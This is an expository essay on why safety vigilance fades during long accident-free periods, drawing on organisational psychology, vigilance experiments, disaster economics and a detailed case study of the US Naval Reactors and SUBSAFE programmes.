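# How institutions stay vigilant through long periods without incidents

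## Why does vigilance fade when nothing goes wrong?

A nuclear power station, an air traffic control service or a flood defence agency may go decades without the disaster it guards against. A quiet period is a stretch in which a known hazard causes no disaster. Vigilance is the continuing effort to look for, report and correct signs of danger, whether or not harm has occurred recently, and it is difficult to sustain during quiet periods. Inspections cost money and drills interrupt work, and each year without an accident makes both seem a little less necessary, even though the hazard may not have changed.

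Psychologists have studied fading vigilance in people who watch screens, economists in people who buy insurance, political scientists in voters, and sociologists in organisations that run dangerous machinery. The governments and companies that oversee frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now face the same problem, with a hazard that changes while they are watching it.

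### How caution wears away inside organisations

In 1987 the organisational psychologist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event", a phrase later writers applied to safety. He meant that people have to keep producing reliability by noticing and correcting small disturbances, and that when they succeed, nothing happens. A constant outcome gives people nothing to attend to, and nobody can count the accidents that good work prevented. A finance director looking at a blank accident record cannot tell a crew that works hard at safety from a lucky one. Fieldwork supports Weick's claim that people have to keep producing this outcome. In *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022) review decades of observation in aviation, nuclear power, electricity grids and the navy, and conclude that safety there consisted of certain activities rather than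 an absence of errors. The accident record can stay clean for years after those activities lapse.

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason described how organisations gradually lose their margin of protection. Every hazardous enterprise has to produce something and also protect people from the process, and the two goals compete for the same money and time. Managers learn about production every day from output, revenue and delays, but they rarely learn about protection, and often only through an accident. Organisations that begin with a comfortable margin let it shrink through neglect, or use a safety improvement to increase output, as nineteenth-century mine owners did when the new safety lamp let them work seams that had been too gassy before. After an accident they restore the margin for a while, and then it shrinks again. Reason's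 remedy was chronic unease, the habit of not treating a good safety record as proof that the system is safe.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, also writing in 1997, described a similar movement as the sum of many small, sensible choices. He pictured work inside a space with three edges. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and they lose control of the hazard beyond the third. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff look for easier ways of working, and both pressures push work towards the third edge, a movement safety researchers call drift. People feel the first two edges every week but may not feel the third until they cross it, because in a system with several layers of defence somebody can disable one layer and see no effect while the others hold.

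The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the history of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, though the design allowed for no such damage. Engineers analysed each case, concluded that enough margin remained and, after the shuttle returned safely, treated similar damage on the next flight as expected. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because none has yet caused harm. On her account, it could happen without anyone breaking the rules, since the engineers followed NASA's review procedures and reviewers accepted the damage each time. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, notes that Vaughan counted constant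 budget pressure among the causes.

Safeguards can also weaken vigilance. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that each *Challenger* joint had a second O-ring as a backup, which helped convince managers that a cold-weather launch was survivable. The first ring's failure then led to the second's. The pattern continued after the *Challenger* accident in 1986. Foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank for two decades when a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) add in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the programme had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time, each allowing flight with a potential problem unresolved, compared with a total of just over 4,000 components whose failure could lead to the loss of the vehicle. Before the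 *Columbia* accident, NASA also gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a space station construction deadline.

Rasmussen's drift and Vaughan's normalisation call for different remedies. People under pressure may know quite well where the limit of safe operation is and still move towards it, and more money or a firmer rule can hold them back. People who have normalised a deviation believe the limit is somewhere else, so they will spend the extra money on other things. Both accounts also share a weakness as evidence, because they are based mostly on working backwards from disasters, which will nearly always turn up some earlier slackening. Few investigators study organisations that slackened just as much without a disaster. Experiments and population data do not have this problem.

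### Watchkeepers and screeners

During the Second World War, British airmen on submarine patrol over the Bay of Biscay missed more radar blips the longer they kept watch, although they were well trained and had every reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He sat people in front of a plain dial whose pointer moved in regular steps, and asked them to report when it occasionally made a double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in *Workload Transition*, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent within half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern, and some found that half of the loss occurred within the first fifteen minutes.

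*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still dispute exactly what declines. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such tasks, distinguishes sensitivity (d′), which is how well an observer can tell a signal from background, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the observer demands before reporting a signal. A watchkeeper can miss more signals because d′ has fallen or because the criterion has risen, but a higher criterion also reduces false alarms. Many experiments found that misses rose and false alarms fell, as a higher criterion would predict. One explanation in *Vigilance and Target Detection* is that observers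 learn how rare the signals are and adjust, which would be a rational response to experience. Other experiments found a real loss of sensitivity, and Klein and Feltmate raise a third possibility, that people on a long watch stop attending for stretches. If the rational explanation is even partly right, it is bad news for institutions, because vigilance then fades even in people who are neither lazy nor tired, as they learn that signals are rare.

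Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested the effect of rarity directly in 2005. Their observers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of airport baggage screening. Observers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Each picture stayed on the screen until the observer answered, so observers had time to find the tools but had learned to give up earlier.

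An early objection was that the misses were slips of the hand by people who had fallen into a rhythm of answering "absent", and in one experiment observers who could correct their last answer caught many of their errors. But the effect has survived repeated attempts to remove it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several that failed: making people wait before answering, splitting the display in two, and using an eye tracker to show people which areas they had not yet looked at. They also cite studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that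 appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among L shapes, with a T present in one display in ten. Adding 50 extra displays with known targets, each followed by feedback, raised the share of real targets the students found without increasing false alarms. In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O, and they improved mainly at finding whichever letter appeared more often in the extra displays. A further experiment suggested that feedback alone did not explain the gain, and that the extra targets also helped by making targets seem less rare. Artificial events can therefore substitute for missing real ones, but only if they look like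 them.

These experiments last minutes or hours, but an institution has to stay alert for decades and, unlike a lone watchkeeper, can rotate its staff. Claims that vigilance fades over years therefore need separate evidence.

### Households and voters

Flood insurance in the United States makes a good natural experiment. Ordinary home policies exclude flooding, so owners decide each year whether to buy separate cover from a federal programme, which does not raise their premiums after a flood. Detailed flood maps are public. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked insurance purchases across the country for 18 years, a period with 643 floods serious enough for a presidential disaster declaration. In flooded communities, the number of policies per head rose by up to 9 per cent and then fell steadily. After nine years the effect was statistically indistinguishable from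 zero. When a second flood hit the same place, purchases rose and fell in the same way.

Gallagher assumed that each community's flood risk stayed constant, and found no sign that a flood in one year made another more likely in the next. Most places had decades of flood records, so owners who used the whole record would hardly have reacted to one more flood. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one increased their flood insurance purchases by a third as much as the flooded community did, even when their flood histories were quite different. People seem to have reacted to having recently seen a flood.

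Flood insurance purchases may fall back after a flood because residents forget it, or because residents who remember it move away and sell to people who never experienced it. Gallagher could not follow individual households and so could not cleanly separate these explanations, but purchases fell back faster in communities with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers play some role. An organisation with high staff turnover could lose its caution in the same way, even if no employee forgets anything.

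Public budgets depend on voters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster but, on average, did not respond to money spent on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle, and about $15 when they included later years. These are averages, so the next dollar would prevent somewhat less damage if the government already funds the most urgent projects. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

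Healy and Malhotra offer several reasons why voters might behave this way. Relief cheques go to specific people, while a levee gives everybody a little protection. The levee's benefit may come years after the president who funded it has left office. To value the levee at all, voters also have to imagine the damage that would have happened without it, which is a non-event in Weick's sense.

Voters may not actually be indifferent to prevention. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that election data cannot show what people want. In their national surveys, large majorities supported more spending on prevention and preferred it to relief, even when they had to accept higher taxes or hear opposing arguments. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suspect that most voters never hear about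 prevention spending, and they cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), a university summary of a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, likewise attributes opposition to preparedness to missing or mistaken information about its advantages rather than a lack of disaster experience.

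The two sets of findings are compatible. Healy and Malhotra measured rewards at the polls, while Gilens and colleagues measured preferences, and a politician who gets no credit for prevention has little reason to fund it, whatever voters would say if asked. The disagreement still matters for choosing a remedy. If voters did not care about prevention, only rules that remove politicians' control over the money would help. Publicity might also help if voters care but do not know about it.

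### How little a clean record proves

A long run without an accident is some evidence that a system is safe, so one could argue that relaxing is reasonable. A short calculation shows how strong that evidence is.

Suppose that accidents strike each reactor in a fleet at a constant average rate λ per year, and that the reactors are independent of one another. The probability of seeing no accident in n reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) is then exp(−λn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, set this probability to 5 per cent:

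exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without an incident, statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the incident rate, because any higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in twenty.

By 2003 the US Naval Reactors programme, which is responsible for the reactors in American warships, had accumulated 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident, a record few organisations in any dangerous industry can match. From that record, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/5,400, or 0.00056 accidents a year for each reactor. For the programme's 103 reactors together, that is about 0.057 a year. On the record alone, the fleet could still have been averaging one accident about every 17 years. The 5,400 reactor-years amount to only about 52 years of running 103 reactors, and a fleet averaging one accident every 17 years or so would go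 52 years without one about one time in twenty.

The true rate may have been far lower than the bound. Engineers can justify much more confidence in a reactor by understanding its physics, inspecting it and studying its minor faults than by counting accidents. But that confidence depends on the analysis and inspections, which an organisation tends to cut when it takes the accident count as sufficient proof of safety.

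A shorter record gives a higher upper bound on the accident rate. For a single plant with 40 quiet years, the bound is 3/40 per year, or one accident in about 13 years. One more quiet year adds almost no information. For the naval fleet, another 103 reactor-years without an accident would have lowered the bound by about 2 per cent.

Assuming that reactors are independent and that the accident rate is constant makes the record look more reassuring than it should. Reactors that share a design, a supplier or a training school can share a hidden flaw, so 103 of them running for a year provide much less evidence than 103 separate tests. A constant rate also leaves out ageing equipment and everything that Reason, Rasmussen and Vaughan described. If people relax because the record is good, the rate rises as the record lengthens, and the older years become weaker evidence about the next one. They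 are weaker still if the hazard itself is growing, as it may be with a fast-moving technology.

### Can an organisation resist the fading?

Sociologists have argued over this since the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Charles Perrow began the argument by claiming that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part rapidly changes others and leaves no time to intervene. Small faults in such systems combine and spread before anybody understands what is happening, and Perrow called the result a normal accident. Adding safety devices may not help, since each one adds complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted inside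 the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

A group at Berkeley around Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin started from the opposite observation, that some dangerous organisations do far better than expected. They studied American air traffic control, a Californian electricity company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. Their work led to the idea of the high-reliability organisation, which runs a hazardous system for years with very few serious accidents. Weick and his colleagues later identified five habits of these organisations: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, close attention to operations, a commitment to resilience, and deference to expertise over rank. Preoccupation with failure is close to chronic unease. Dekker and colleagues write that people in such organisations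 even assume that current success makes future success less likely.

Leveson and colleagues, who come largely from engineering, think both camps made mistakes. Perrow classified whole industries by complexity and coupling, but his classification does not match their accident rates. He put airliners and nuclear weapons in his most dangerous category, yet flying is very safe and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. He put chemical plants and oil refineries among the safer systems, yet they have many accidents. Perrow also treated redundancy as the only way to make a system safer, although designers can often eliminate a hazard or loosen the coupling.

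The Berkeley group had picked easier cases than it supposed. Air traffic control is safe because its designers uncoupled its parts, using separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft to give controllers time to correct mistakes. The researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert flights without much consequence. Dulac and colleagues add that safety in these organisations was more or less the purpose of the work, or at least did not compete with it, and that people knew their technology almost completely. The shuttle programme had neither advantage. Telling such a programme to put safety first does not settle how much risk to accept on a given launch.

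Most of this criticism is persuasive, but the nuclear weapons example is weaker than it looks. It too rests on a clean record, and by the 3/n rule, sixty years without an accidental detonation cannot rule out a rate of one every 20 years. Leveson and colleagues come close to this point when they say that the political scientist Scott Sagan's catalogue of narrow escapes with nuclear weapons could support either theory, as proof of luck or of good defences. The Berkeley researchers were also more modest than many of their followers. Bourrier recalls that they did not set out to make recommendations, and that they originally applied the label only where society demanded operation without failure.

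That outside demand may matter more than anything in the organisation's own culture. Schulman (2021), a member of the original group, argues that high-reliability organisations rest on public dread. People condemn most accidents afterwards and then move on, but they live in steady fear of a few possible events, such as a release of radiation or a collision between airliners. This dread threatens the organisation, but it also secures money, political backing and strict regulation, and it lets operators shut down when unsure without losing the regulator's support. Without it, managers would have to justify the cost of each precaution every year.

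Schulman's other conditions are a mature technology, operators who agree on what counts as an error, and a forbidden event that everybody would recognise at once. Organisations that develop new and untried systems fall outside the model, as does much of public health. Americans tolerated between 12,000 and 61,000 influenza deaths a year in the 2010s, spread over many separate cases, and never built the spare hospital capacity that a pandemic would need. Schulman thought it at least as likely as not that after some years without another pandemic, attention would fade and the responsible organisations would again struggle for resources.

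His argument comes from case studies, and nobody has measured how much of a safety budget is due to dread. It is also unclear whether dread lasts. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 each renewed the fear of nuclear power, so that fear has never had to last through a very long quiet period. Gallagher's homeowners returned to their old habits within nine years when no new flood reminded them of the risk.

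## How has the US Naval Reactors program stayed uneasy for so long?

In August 2002 NASA set out to compare its safety practices with those of the US Navy's submarine force. The organisations it studied included Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy that manages the Navy's reactors from design to disposal. The two sides held a detailed meeting on 30 January 2003. Two days later the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry, and the exchange stopped until April.

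A report published in July 2003 (NASA, 2003) describes in unusual detail how Naval Reactors works. NASA's team relied mostly on briefings, and the programme's director of reactor safety checked the factual chapters, so the report shows the organisation as its managers saw it. Under the 3/n rule, the programme's long record without a reactor accident proves little on its own, and many of its routines make sense only if its managers thought so too.

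### An admiral who stays for eight years

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded Naval Reactors in 1948 and ran it for almost 34 years. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 to preserve the powers of the post, and Congress wrote its provisions into law in 1984 and 1999. Bowman (2003), who was then the director, explains in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science* that the director is a four-star admiral who holds senior positions in both the Navy and the Department of Energy and serves an eight-year term. This was the longest fixed term of any post in the American military.

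A director with eight years to serve is more likely than a manager who expects to move on in two to still be in charge when a postponed repair leads to a breakdown. The law does not guarantee that a director will stay all eight years, however. Admiral John Richardson became director in late 2012 and left in 2015 to become Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer.

The director of Naval Reactors is responsible for both the performance and the safety of the reactors, and so is nearly everyone below. A safety section analyses possible accidents and comments on proposals, but it is one of about 25 sections and has no special veto. The engineer who proposes a change remains responsible for its safety, and the programme expects engineers to treat their decisions as theirs for the rest of their careers, so nobody can assume that worrying is the safety section's job. The drawback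 is that one admiral weighs safety against everything else the Navy wants, with little outside supervision. When NASA visited, outside safety review consisted mainly of the civilian nuclear regulator's assessment of new reactor designs and an occasional investigation by Congress's auditors.

### Letters, dissent and fixed fees

Headquarters had only about 380 staff in 2003. The heads of its sections, the field offices and the main contractors, about 40 people in all, reported directly to the director. Section heads usually had no more than two levels of engineers below them.

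This small structure generated a lot of letters to the director. The heads of the field offices and the contractors' general managers wrote every two weeks, and many of the managers one level down wrote every four weeks. Captains of nuclear-powered ships wrote every quarter while their ships were operating and every month while they were in for maintenance. Anyone who raised an issue in a letter also had to discuss it with the responsible engineers at headquarters. The letters were due even when nothing had gone wrong, so the director kept hearing from the ships and laboratories during calm periods.

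Technical decisions also had to be made in writing. An engineer answering a contractor's proposal sent the reply to every section it might affect, and a pink copy went to the director, who could stop it. Each reviewer had to be satisfied with the effect on their own speciality and with the action as a whole. If two engineers could not agree, the one who objected wrote a dissent and the director heard both sides. When nobody objected, managers were supposed to look for objections themselves. Bowman told NASA's team that he was uncomfortable making a far-reaching decision without hearing differing opinions.

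The programme made chronic unease part of office procedure, which depends on people willing to argue with an admiral. At least two senior engineers interviewed every officer who applied to operate the reactors, and then the director did. The director also interviewed every engineer who applied to headquarters. Headquarters engineers committed to five years, after which the programme offered the best of them permanent positions. Navy staff at headquarters wore civilian clothes so that rank would not stop a junior officer who knew about metals from contradicting a captain who didn't.

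The three main contractors were paid their costs plus a fixed fee, with no bonuses, so they earned nothing extra for finishing early or reporting a year without problems. Makers of important components usually had fixed-price contracts, which let them keep whatever they saved.

### Audits and self-criticism

Naval Reactors kept its own staff at the places it supervised, about 70 at each of its two laboratories and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. The shipyard staff watched work on any of the three daily shifts, usually unannounced, and could stop an operation they thought unsafe. If a staff member ordered a training reactor shut down, it could not restart without the director's agreement.

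Every two years, about 20 senior people from headquarters also examined each training site and each shipyard that did nuclear work. The official with technical authority over a requirement was expected to help audit it. Professional auditors with a checklist can establish whether a yard follows a rule, but the official who wrote the rule can also notice that it no longer makes sense or that welders have found a reasonable way around it.

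Before the team arrived, the site had to write an honest account of its own weaknesses. The resident field office then wrote its view of the site, and the team compared both accounts with what it found. If the site's self-assessment had missed a problem, the team criticised the site and questioned whether its managers could judge their own work. Reporting few faults makes a manager look good in many organisations, but here it was risky because the team was about to look for the same faults.

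Reactor operators had to requalify every two years, and on most ships they took a written exam at least monthly. Once a year, a board of four to seven examiners spent two or three days aboard each ship, testing the whole engineering department and watching it handle simulated emergencies.

In the early 1990s the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, spent 14 months investigating the programme's laboratories and sites, with free access to people and records. It found that the field offices had carried out 919 formal audits at the laboratories in three years, more than one every working day. One laboratory had written 199 reports of radiological deficiencies in a single month. Nearly all the problems were minor, and the GAO told Congress that it had found no significant deficiencies. The GAO's investigation is the best outside evidence for the system in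 NASA's report, though it covered land sites, not ships at sea.

### Small events in place of missing accidents

Naval Reactors has never had a reactor accident, so it has to learn from lesser problems. It sorts problems into a pyramid with a reactor accident at the tip. Below that are incidents, then near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), and at the bottom a wide layer of small deficiencies. After any incident, the ship's captain or the head of the site had to write directly to the director. Management usually held a formal review after a near miss. The director could take up a problem at any level, however trivial it looked.

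Future captains heard one instructor talk about megacuries of radioactivity and the next about picocuries, which are 10¹⁸ times smaller. The talks taught that people who worry about picocuries will not have to deal with megacuries. Researchers dispute how far minor events and disasters share causes, but reporting minor events can be useful even where the causes differ, because it keeps people practised in noticing and fixing faults.

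When something went wrong, managers quickly gathered everyone involved for a meeting, called a critique, to establish what had happened without assigning blame and to agree on immediate corrections. For the most significant events, they usually held a second meeting on underlying causes, which senior site managers attended. They sorted causes into procedures, materials, people and design, and could name more than one for the same event. The ship or site then reported the event and its proposed remedy, and headquarters engineers judged whether the remedy was good enough. The report also went to other parts of the programme that might have the same fault.

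In 1991 the GAO also read over 1,700 of the roughly 12,000 such reports from the programme's nine land-based prototype reactors. The reports it read typically concerned blown fuses, loose wires and slips by trainees. The first of those reactors started up in 1953, so the total works out to more than 300 reports a year.

That steady supply of small faults may offset the effect of rarity seen in Wolfe's search experiments, since people who write up blown fuses every week do not come to expect to find nothing. But the extra targets that Becker and colleagues added helped mainly with the most common kind, so a crew might become very good at finding loose wires without getting better at recognising the start of an unfamiliar accident.

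### An accident borrowed from NASA

Naval Reactors used other organizations' disasters to teach about accidents it had not had itself. Its training drew on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the 1961 explosion of SL-1, an Army reactor in Idaho, which killed three men. From 1996 its Knolls laboratory also taught a three-hour seminar called "The Challenger Accident Re-examined", based partly on Diane Vaughan's book.

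The seminar began with the engineering of the O-ring failure and a timeline of the decisions that led to the launch. Participants then openly discussed technical lessons and why managers need to seek out minority opinions. On 15 May 2003 a group of NASA managers attended the 143rd presentation. By then more than 5,000 people in the programme had taken the course, about 35 at a time.

*Challenger* suits this purpose better than a reactor accident might. Reactor engineers can more easily dismiss a failure of a Soviet design or a badly run civilian plant than a launch decision by capable engineers who followed their own review procedures. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who took the seminar later raised more objections, so the case for it rests on plausibility and on how long the programme kept paying for it. The Navy was teaching the accident more systematically than NASA, whose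 own team noted that the agency did not formally require its project managers to take recurring training in safety-critical decisions.

### SUBSAFE

The Navy has a similar programme for flooding. On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives the Navy's reconstruction. *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During her last shipyard period, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. About 14 per cent of those were substandard, which implied more than 400 substandard joints in the whole boat.

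While *Thresher* was at depth, one or more joints probably failed and flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice had probably blocked the air pipes. An organisation's safety record depends partly on how it defines the events it counts. Naval Reactors can still claim a clean record because the reactor itself did not have an accident, even though the loss of reactor power helped to sink the submarine.

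Less than two months later, the Navy created SUBSAFE to keep water out of its submarines and to let them surface if water gets in. For each submarine, the Navy uses a set of diagrams to mark a certification boundary around everything that matters for those two tasks. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor. Each job inside the boundary must produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as test results and signed work records. The Navy will not certify the submarine without that evidence, however good the work was.

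Certification also has to remain valid through decades of repairs. Any later work inside the boundary needs a written authorisation, signatures from the people who do and check the work, and an independent review before the job closes. Some parts need inspection at fixed intervals, and a submarine that misses one may not dive unless the Navy grants a waiver. Audits cover individual boats when they are built or come out of a major overhaul, as well as the organisations that do SUBSAFE work, including the Navy's own headquarters.

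Unlike Naval Reactors, which concentrates power, SUBSAFE divides it. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a separate engineering authority owns the technical requirements, and a safety office checks compliance. Any of the three can halt a certification. In the first report from the same exchange, NASA (2002) found SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure because, without money for certification, a submarine cannot get the certificate it needs to go to sea.

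Every year, headquarters staff who work on submarines watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The trainers remind them that people were dying as the hull collapsed.

Sullivan cites the Navy's record of submarine losses as proof of SUBSAFE's success. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, an average of one every three years. It has since lost one, USS *Scorpion*, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. NAVSEA, the naval command that runs SUBSAFE, also reports that no certified submarine has sunk.

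The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect. Five of the 16 losses came between 1941 and 1944, when the Navy was training crews in a hurry, some of them in very old boats. From 1945 until SUBSAFE began, it lost three, or about one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by 2026, so submarines have clearly become safer. But of those three, only *Thresher* is thought to have sunk because a pipe failed. USS *Cochino* sank in 1949 after battery explosions and fire, and USS *Stickleback* sank in 1958 after a collision. The Navy also replaced its diesel boats with nuclear ones and later reduced the fleet. SUBSAFE probably accounts for part of the improvement, but its share can't be determined from the loss record. More direct evidence came in January 2005, when USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the pressure hull held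 and the crew brought her to the surface.

### What the system missed

*Scorpion* also shows how soon the pressure to postpone safety work returned. According to the Congressional Record (1999), the Navy sometimes deferred part of a submarine's safety work to a later overhaul because of urgent operations, and limited how deep the submarine could dive in the meantime. *Scorpion* had a shortened overhaul in 1967. According to a memorandum of April 1968, she was not expected to be fully certified until 1974, eleven years after the loss of *Thresher*. Sullivan may be right that the evidence points to a cause SUBSAFE would not have addressed, but the perfect record of certified submarines excludes those whose certification the Navy had postponed.

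By the mid-1980s SUBSAFE had slackened. The Navy ordered an evaluation of the whole programme in 1984 and set up the independent safety office in September 1985. Audits found discrepancies inside the certification boundary, and a number of SUBSAFE components failed. A group of senior engineers then reviewed the submarine yards, with more urgency after the loss of *Challenger* in January 1986. Sullivan told Congress that they found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. This happened only about twenty years after SUBSAFE began, despite annual training and solemn memories of *Thresher*. But the Navy looked for the problem and found it without losing another submarine, while NASA had failed to do the same with its O-rings before it lost *Challenger*.

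A deception at the Bradken foundry in Tacoma, Washington, lasted much longer. The foundry made steel castings that shipbuilders used in submarine hulls. From 1985 to 2017, its director of metallurgy falsified strength and toughness results to pass metal that had failed the tests. She did this for at least 240 batches, about half the steel of that type the foundry made for the Navy. The fraud began in the same year as the new safety office and outlasted the review of 1986 to 1988. It came to light when a metallurgist due to replace her noticed suspicious figures. She pleaded guilty in 2021. No hull is known to have failed because of the castings, but the Navy had to spend money checking and monitoring the affected submarines.

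SUBSAFE relies on documents, and in this case the documents were false. NASA's team had counted four organisations whose quality checks extended into the main submarine builder's supply chain. More people reading the same certificates would not have helped much, because someone had to retest the metal to find the problem.

In February 2014 the Navy announced that sailors at Naval Reactors' training site near Charleston, South Carolina, had been sharing the answers to an examination they had to pass to qualify as instructors on the training reactors. The Navy learned of the cheating when a sailor who was offered the answers reported it. Investigators later traced it back at least seven years, and the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors from the nuclear programme. If headquarters was still evaluating its training sites every two years, about three of its teams had missed the cheating.

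In both cases the formal checks failed, and the deception came to light because someone saw something odd and spoke up. Naval Reactors tries to build a culture in which people do this, but it took seven years in one case and 32 in the other. Letters, critiques and event reports work well for faults that people are willing to admit, but much less well against somebody who falsifies the record. Relying heavily on examinations and certificates also gives people more reason to falsify them. Other deceptions may have gone undiscovered. *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014), which a retired admiral presented to a federal nuclear safety board in the year of the cheating scandal, lists the main challenges to submarine safety as ignorance, arrogance and complacency, but the list should also include dishonesty.

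### What NASA copied

In August 2003, the board that investigated the *Columbia* accident presented Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as models for NASA. It recommended an independent engineering authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. Its funding would come from headquarters and have no connection with the shuttle's schedule or costs. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

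These recommendations resemble SUBSAFE much more than Naval Reactors. In a comparison published a month earlier, NASA had pointed out that Naval Reactors was organised rather like the shuttle programme, since both settled most technical disputes inside their own chain of command. Yet Naval Reactors had an unblemished record, while the shuttle programme had lost two crews despite having more outside reviewers. So neither formal independence nor the number of reviewers can explain the difference.

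Naval Reactors and NASA differed more in how they treated their own rules. Naval Reactors wrote requirements it believed people could meet, and enforced them. If many people asked for exceptions, it took that as a sign the requirement needed rewriting. NASA knowingly wrote some requirements that were out of reach, so waivers became routine.

NASA acted on the advice and in 2003 opened an engineering and safety centre to run its own tests and analyses, independent of any project. It then made its chief engineer the technical authority and gave named experts formal warrants to rule on their specialities, as the Navy does. In 2006, after a change of administrator, NASA dropped the warrants and passed the authority down through the engineering departments of its field centres. This was simpler but left the engineers closer to the projects they judged.

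That summer the chief engineer and the head of safety both declined to approve the launch of *Discovery*, because foam might still break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections but launched anyway, because he reasoned that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* came back safely. Naval Reactors follows a similar practice, in which people dissent openly and one accountable person then decides, but the *Columbia* board had wanted its independent authority to do more than voice objections.

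NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions after *Columbia* and lost none. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three.

The usual objection to the Navy model is that few other organisations could follow it. Naval Reactors makes one kind of product for one customer. Its laboratories do no other work, many of its suppliers depend on it, and each design builds on the last. Its reactors are also designed to fail slowly, which gives operators time to correct a mistake, whereas a fault in a shuttle could kill the crew within seconds. Admiral Sullivan likewise linked the submarine force's uniform training and standards to its single product line. Admiral Bowman declined to prescribe changes for NASA and warned that nobody could create such a culture quickly or by directive.

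After the Cold War, the Navy's submarine orders fell from five a year to one every two years. Four naval shipyards closed, and by 1998 the command responsible for submarines was losing about 750 engineers a year. NASA's team found that clear written requirements had helped the Navy and its main builder get through the cuts. Detailed rules can evidently preserve some caution while experienced people are leaving, but only where the technology changes slowly enough for rules written a decade ago to remain correct. That condition limits where the Navy's approach can work more than money does.

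### The programme in 2026

Admiral William Houston became director of Naval Reactors in January 2024. In April 2026 he told a Senate subcommittee that he still personally interviewed hundreds of officer candidates (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). A training reactor in New York State had by then resumed work after a refuelling that took several years.

Houston also described a recent test of how well the programme retains its skills. It had refuelled two Los Angeles-class submarines, a job it had not done on that class for nearly 15 years, using reactor cores that had been in storage for decades. He credited staff whose expertise spans several generations. He was asking for money at the time and had reason to praise them, but the programme had kept people who could do a job it rarely needs, and organisations tend to lose such people during long quiet periods.

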